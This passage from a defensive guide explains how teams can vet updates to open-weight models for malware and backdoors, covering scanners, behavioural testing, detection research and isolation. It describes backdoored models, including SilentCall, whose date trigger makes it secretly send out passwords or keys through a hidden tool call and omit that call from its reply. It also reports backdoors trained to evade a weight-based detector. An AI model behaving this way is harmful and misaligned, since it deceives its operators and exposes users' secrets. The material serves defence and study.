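A missing warning may also mean that no scan has finished. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file without a result may still be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. The guide says scanning can take a few minutes, but some scanners still had the fake Qwen2 model in their queue after three days. It also says that every file goes through the malware scanner at each commit, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 GB limit that Cornelißen found in the documentation. A team should assume that nobody has scanned the large files, and should run its own scanner on them.

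Scanners can also give different results for the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, or the reverse. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a weight file is not always malicious, so some warnings are false alarms. A new warning on an update still deserves attention if the previous version had none.

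A more thorough scanner can track how the code uses data instead of searching only for suspicious function names. Zhao and colleagues built one and ran it for over three months on an internal copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700.

### Testing the new version against the old

Scanners can't evaluate the weights, so the team has to test how the model behaves. It gives the old and new versions the same prompts, with the same software and settings, and examines the answers that differ. The team should turn off any randomness in how the model picks words, so that most differences come from the update.

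The formula for spotting changes in hosted models applies here too. If a share *q* of all prompts sets off the bad behavior and the team always recognises it, *N* random prompts will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. For *q* = 1% and *N* = 300, this is about 95%. The chance falls quickly for rarer behavior:

| Share of prompts that set it off | Chance with 300 prompts | Chance with 3,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 95% |
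|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | About 3 billion |

The last row reasonably approximates a secret trigger made of several unusual words. Even a test of a million prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

A trigger can be a date instead of a phrase. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which a model that operates software tools behaved correctly until the system clock reached a chosen year. From then on, it added a second tool call that sent out passwords or keys in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and it never mentioned the call in its reply. In any test with the clock set before that year, *q* is zero. A team could test with the clock set forward, but an attacker could choose some other condition.

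The testers also have to recognise the bad behavior. If they notice only one harmful answer in five, because the rest look like ordinary mistakes, then *q* drops from 1% to an effective 0.2%, and 300 prompts give a 45% chance of detecting it instead of 95%. Questions with known answers help. Suppose the new version fails 20 questions that the old one answered correctly, and correctly answers 8 that the old one failed. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The drop in quality could be accidental, but the team should read those 20 answers before going further.

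The test prompts should come from the model's real work and stay private, so that an attacker can't train the model to pass the test. They also need to be run on the exact file the team will use, after any compression.

### Detecting backdoors in the weights

Researchers have developed methods that search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples attackers used to train them. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and picks out recurring phrases as possible triggers. It then measures whether the model's attention concentrates on a phrase regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the phrase makes the model's answers much less varied. An incomplete trigger often activates the backdoor too, which makes the search easier.

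According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on the meaning of a conversation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. In their own method, they train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about ten thousand harmless prompts. These prompts probably don't include the trigger, so the second model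 learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden part. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the topics on which the models' internal activity differs most.

In tests, prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stood out, so a defender could find the right topic without guessing the exact trigger. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, against 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method therefore gives a person a list of topics to investigate, not a yes-or-no answer. A team that trusts the old version of a model could use it as the second model when checking an update.

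Khilar's method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model and measures how strongly the difference affects each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Legitimate retraining also produces large differences, so Khilar compares the results with those from about five clean models trained from the same base. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors and, after a correction, flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade the method, it failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

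The models in that study had at most half a billion parameters. Khilar notes that another detector that reads only weights distinguished clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. Six clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass six in a row about 5% of the time.

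A team can also search for triggers without examining the weights, by sending the model prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models this way. One variant, which repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it, found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts and gave a false alarm in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 137 attempts would find a trigger with 95% probability, but the same number on a clean model would raise at least one false alarm about 21% of the time. The results varied a lot between models, so 137 attempts could be far too few for some.

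| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | None | The weights |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, none of 8 trained to evade it | 0 of 6 clean models | The weights, a trusted base and about five clean relatives |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts | Only the ability to send prompts |

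A low false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose that one update in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean updates. Among a million updates, it would find 88 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 115 would be real. A team could still use the scanner to decide which updates to examine more closely, but it couldn't reject an update because of an alarm alone.

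The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also reports mixed results for methods that reconstruct triggers. These methods performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but they often needed a lot of computing power and struggled with triggers that looked like normal data. Mathematical proofs also show that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method. These proofs apply to attackers who construct the weights directly, and so far only to certain kinds of network, so they may not apply to backdoors added through training.

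### Limiting the damage

Since a harmful update may pass every check, the team should first load it on a machine with no network access and no passwords or keys. This precaution makes sense even for file formats considered safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six previously unknown flaws, each of which would have let a model file run an attacker's code, in loading tools that their makers promoted as secure.

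Malicious code can still steal data from a server that blocks every website except the hub. The code in the fake Llama model collected passwords and keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends that servers be able to download from the hub but not upload to it. Downloading the files on one machine and loading them on another that has no outside connection is safer still.

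Isolation doesn't make a model's answers trustworthy. A coding model with no network access can suggest insecure code, which a developer may copy into a real program. If the model operates tools, the team can give it only the ones it needs, require a person to approve payments, and record every call. In the SilentCall experiment, monitoring the tool calls exposed the attack that ordinary tests had missed.

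An internal copy of approved models keeps unreviewed updates off production machines. Cornelißen advises teams to distribute exactly the file they have checked. Teams can also keep using the copy if the publisher deletes the model or the hub is unavailable.

The team can then introduce the new version gradually. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, 1,000 requests will have gone to it after two days, instead of 20,000. But a small trial also exposes fewer faults. If the bad behavior affects one request in 10,000, the trial has only about a 10% chance of encountering it in those two days. Gradual introduction also does little against code that steals passwords while loading, because one machine may hold all the passwords the attacker needs.

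Returning to the old version should take minutes, and the team should practise it before an emergency. The team needs to keep the old weights together with the matching tokenizer, template, settings and software. Some changes need more preparation. For example, if a search service uses a model to turn documents into lists of numbers, the team also has to keep the old index, because the old model can't search numbers that the new one produced. If malicious code has already run, the team must also rebuild the machine and replace every password and key that the code could have read.

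### One update from start to finish

Suppose a company answers customers' questions with an 8-billion-parameter model pinned to a full commit hash. One Monday, its daily check records a new commit, and in the notes the publisher promises better answers in Spanish. The company waits seven days, and the same commit is still the newest on main.

An engineer downloads the files to an isolated machine and records their hashes. The publisher has signed the release with the same identity as earlier versions. The engineer compares the files with the earlier version and finds new weights of the expected size, two changed lines in the chat template and one changed Python function. The template change fixes the punctuation around Spanish names. The Python function now downloads a word list from another website, a change missing from the release notes. The engineer asks the publisher about it, and they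 replace the download with a file in the repository. This creates a new commit, so the waiting period starts again.

A week later, the engineer repeats the comparison and finds only the promised correction. The hub's scanners report no problems, and the company's own scanner finds nothing in the large files. The two versions give noticeably different answers to 41 of 300 test prompts. A colleague reads all 41 and finds better Spanish in most, but also three wrong statements about refunds, where the old version had answered correctly. The company decides it can correct the refund answers with clearer instructions to the model, and runs the test again.

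The company then adds the new version to its internal store and sends it 5% of requests for three days. Nobody finds a new problem, so the company moves the remaining requests to it and keeps the old version ready for a month. These checks don't rule out a backdoor with a secret trigger, but the model has no access to payments or customer passwords, which limits the damage a backdoor could do.

The times below are rough estimates for one ordinary update, after the team has set up its test machine and written its prompts:

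| Step | Labor | Would a small team keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording new commits and waiting | None once automated | Yes |
| Downloading, checking the signature and recording hashes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Comparing the files | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Reading scanner results and scanning large files | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Running 300 prompts and reading the differences | 2 hours | Yes, with about 50 prompts |
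| Searching the weights for a backdoor | Half a day for a specialist | Only if the model has dangerous permissions |
| Introducing the version gradually | 1 hour over several days | If the service has enough traffic |
| Practising the return to the old version | 30 minutes | Yes, a few times a year |

With 50 prompts, a small team would still have a 92% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in twenty, but only a 39% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. Each update would take the team about an hour and a half of regular work, which it can avoid by skipping updates it doesn't need. The company in the example could have kept its pinned version if it had no Spanish-speaking customers.
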